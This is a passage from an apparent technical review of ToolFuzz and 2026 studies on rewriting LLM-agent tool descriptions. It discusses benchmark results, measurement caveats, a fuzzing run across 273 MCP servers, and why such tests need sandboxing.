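| Tools | Original documentation | Rewrite from documentation | Rewrite from documentation and code | Rewrite with failing requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
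| Terminal | 21.53 | 25.38 | 19.7 | 30.42 |
| File toolkit | 22.22 | 30.06 | 31.9 | 33.35 |
| GitHub toolkit | 62.6 | 64.5 | not tested | 68.75 |

The rewrite with failing requests did best every time. It beat the next-best rewrite by about 5 points for the terminal and 4 for GitHub, but by only 1.5 for the file toolkit. For the file toolkit, nearly all the gain came from rewriting the documentation at all, since the rewrite with source code added 9.7 points, compared with 11.1 for the rewrite with failing requests.

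Even if the test sets had included every task, these leads would amount to only about ten tasks for the terminal, three for the file toolkit and two for GitHub. The actual test sets left some tasks out, so the leads were even smaller. The paper also reports no repeated runs. Agents often give different results on the same task, so a lead of two or three tasks could easily be chance.

The rewrites also differed in more than the failing requests. The prompt that included those requests told the model to add that the agent can call the tool several times to check the state of the file system. The documentation-only prompt contains no such hint, nor does it ask for an analysis of problems or for examples. (The paper does not show the prompt for the rewrite with source code. The figure labelled as that prompt repeats the one with failing requests.)

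This hint may explain part of the terminal's gain. The original documentation was "Run shell commands on this Linux machine." The new version adds instructions to use relative paths, put quotation marks around paths that contain spaces, and call the tool repeatedly if necessary. With this version, the agent passed the earlier prompt set about the law assignment by listing folders several times until it found the file. The advice about quotation marks probably came from the failures, since two failed commands had an unquoted path with a space. But the advice to call the tool repeatedly came from the researchers' prompt. Giving the same hint to the documentation-only rewrite could have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

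### Whether rewriting helps in other studies

Studies from 2026 also find that rewriting tool descriptions often helps. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. Official servers, run by companies such as GitHub and PayPal, did not score significantly better than community ones. The full description of PayPal's invoice tool, for example, was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

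The 97.1% figure probably overstates the harm. Three language models scored the descriptions against a checklist, and a description could fail for lacking good examples. But when Hasan and colleagues removed the examples from their improved descriptions, agents did not do significantly worse. ToolFuzz partly avoids this problem because it looks for failures instead of missing text.

Hasan and colleagues then had a model expand the descriptions and tested four agents on 231 tasks. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. It rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area and fell in four. The median number of steps per task rose by 67%, which makes an agent slower and more expensive.

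The headline increase in steps is less certain than it seems, because for three of the four models, Hasan and colleagues took the original results from an earlier paper instead of running the agents again. They ran the fourth model both ways, and its average fell from 9.5 steps to 7.0 while its success rate rose. That model also received shorter descriptions, because the full ones would have taken up too much of its context window.

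Shorter descriptions sometimes worked better for other models too. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 57.5% of the time with the full descriptions and 67.5% with only each tool's purpose and usage guidelines. The guidelines for a stock-price tool included the useful fact that the end date must be one day after the last day wanted. The tool's full description also had a limitations section with a vague remark about a contradiction, which may have confused the model. A repair should therefore state the missing rule and add as little other text as possible.

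### Whether failing requests help

The evidence is mixed on how much information about agents' failures improves a rewrite. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared plain rewriting with a model trained to rewrite descriptions, using examples that drew on successful and failed agent runs with other tools. On requests that needed several steps, the agent completed 33.5% with the original descriptions, 41.5% after plain rewriting and 44.6% with the trained rewriter. On single-step requests, plain rewriting did slightly better than the trained rewriter. As with ToolFuzz's file toolkit, most of the gain came from rewriting without evidence of how agents had failed.

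Failures mattered more when the problem was choosing between tools. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) worked on a Microsoft agent that sends each request to one or more of nine "skills", which work much like tools. They also tested on a public collection of about 16,000 tools. They measured F1, a score that falls when the agent picks a wrong tool or misses a right one.

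When the agent had to search the whole public collection, descriptions written without looking at failures raised F1 by 1.5 to 2.1 points, while a single rewrite based on misdirected requests raised it by about 4.5 points. When the agent chose from a short, fixed list, the descriptions written without looking at failures lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a few failures were enough, as results changed by less than half a point whether the rewriting process had 5, 10 or 20 examples of each kind per tool. If the same is true of ToolFuzz's erroneous prompts, a developer could repair a tool's documentation with a few of them, and hundreds more would add little. But Zhou and colleagues measured only the choice of tool. Repairing the documentation of arguments may take more examples, because each undocumented rule can cause a different failure.

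In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues at Netflix (2026) tested a program that reads records of past agent runs and then edits a tool's documentation, its code or both. On simulated customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, agents completed 29.5% with the original tools and 36.8% with the edited ones. When the program edited the tools without those records, agents completed only 30.4%, so nearly all of the gain in this test came from the evidence about failures.

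Changes to code seem to have mattered as well. When Ravichandran and colleagues allowed only documentation edits, the result was 31.2%. That version also received no past runs in its opening instructions, although it could open the files that contained them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code changes. In one of their examples, a tool reports how much data a customer has used and the plan's limit. If the code also returns the amount left, the agent doesn't have to calculate it, which is more reliable than explaining the calculation in the documentation.

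The results also show that improvements are hard to measure. On airline tasks, the edited tools scored 7 points higher than the originals, but even with 30 runs of each task the gain was not statistically significant. ToolFuzz's leads over the other rewrites were smaller, at 1.5 to 5 points.

Fewer errors do not always mean more completed tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues rewrote the documentation of three MCP servers in use at Netflix. On one, tool errors fell from 73 to 37, but the agent still completed none of the five test tasks. On another, errors fell from 15 to 10, but the agent completed eight of ten tasks both before and after. A developer who sees fewer crashes after a repair should also check the agent's answers.

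Some tools are hard to document fully. For example, even the people who built a search engine may not know the best way to phrase a query for it (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *OpaqueToolsBench*). Their method repeatedly runs an agent and has a model revise the documentation based on what happened. It beat existing methods of improving documentation by 18.6% on average. For such tools, a single repair after one ToolFuzz run may not be enough.

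Repairs to the documentation can make an agent worse, so a developer should rerun both the requests that failed and a set of ordinary requests that worked before the change. Running each request several times would help separate real changes from chance.

### Running ToolFuzz on 273 MCP servers

In October 2026, Ananto and colleagues ran ToolFuzz on 273 public MCP servers to compare it with ToFu, their own security testing program. This is the largest test of ToolFuzz outside the original paper. They used GPT-4.1-mini to limit the cost, and the run took 21,614 model calls.

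| Type of failure | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime failures | 200 | 77 |
| Correctness failures | 114 | 52 |
| Either type | 237 | 92 |

ToolFuzz reported a failure on about a third of the servers. The share of tools with failures is harder to calculate because many of the servers' 3,405 tools could not run without an account or an outside service.

Ananto and colleagues did not check the correctness failures by hand, and they cite the original paper's 46% false discovery rate. This has a limited effect on the total of 237 tools, because the figures imply that 77 tools had both types of failure and only 37 were counted because of correctness reports alone. The other 200 had at least one real error, though not necessarily one caused by the documentation.

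The run may also have missed failures, because the servers ran as separate processes and ToolFuzz had to choose values by argument type. For the map-search tool, it would have had access to the query's type, which was text, but not to the code that rejected long queries. A developer who can load the tool's Python code directly may get better results than this run did.

ToolFuzz can report no failures even when tools do not work. It reported none for a server offering 123 tools for Sitecore, a system for managing websites. When Ananto and colleagues ran those tools with their own program, only one ever succeeded and the rest failed at login. Perhaps the login errors came back as ordinary text, which ToolFuzz did not recognise as errors. Before trusting a report of no failures, a tester should confirm that the tool can complete at least one normal request.

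The sample also leaves out many tools that companies use. Ananto and colleagues kept only servers that returned at least one successful result in their test environment, which excluded many servers that need a login or a paid service. The original ToolFuzz experiments had a similar gap.

### Why the tests need a sandbox

Ananto and colleagues fuzzed the same servers with their own program and found failures that show why a sandbox matters. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another followed a path out of its assigned folder. A third closed terminal sessions it had not opened, and a fourth started new processes without limit.

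They ran each fuzzer in a sandbox that could read the main file system but not change it, with a private folder for temporary files. Limiting processes and memory would also help with servers like the fourth one.

A local sandbox can't protect anything outside the machine. If a tool sends emails or deletes records from an online service, the test needs a separate account with nothing valuable in it. For example, LangChain's collection includes a tool that sends deletion requests to web addresses, and a sandbox with internet access would let those requests through.

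### Security and combinations of tools

ToolFuzz tests whether an agent can use a tool reliably, not whether the tool is secure. A tool can do something unsafe and still return a normal answer, which gives neither of ToolFuzz's testers anything to report. Ananto and colleagues confirmed security bugs on 118 of the 273 servers, and ToolFuzz reported nothing on 62 of these. It reported failures on the other 56, but those failures may be unrelated to the security bugs.

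ToolFuzz also tests one tool at a time, while most agents have several to choose from. In the side experiment mentioned earlier, 492 requests written for one group of tools, such as map search or file deletion, triggered tools from another. Milev and colleagues don't give the total number of requests tried, so the failure rate is unknown. Some of these mismatches may have been harmless, since a general web search can often answer a question meant for Wikipedia.

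Repairing one tool's documentation can affect other tools. Wang and colleagues gave models a choice of servers that did the same job and found that the models picked the one with standard-compliant documentation 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. A better description can therefore draw requests away from other tools, including some requests that those tools would handle better. ToolFuzz wouldn't detect this if it tested only the repaired tool.

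Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting descriptions helps distinguish tools that are described similarly but do different jobs. When the jobs overlap, the developer may have to merge the tools or add a rule for choosing between them.

Errors can also pass from one tool to the next, for example when an agent finds the wrong paper on PubMed and then gives it to a summarising tool. Later work tests such chains of tools.
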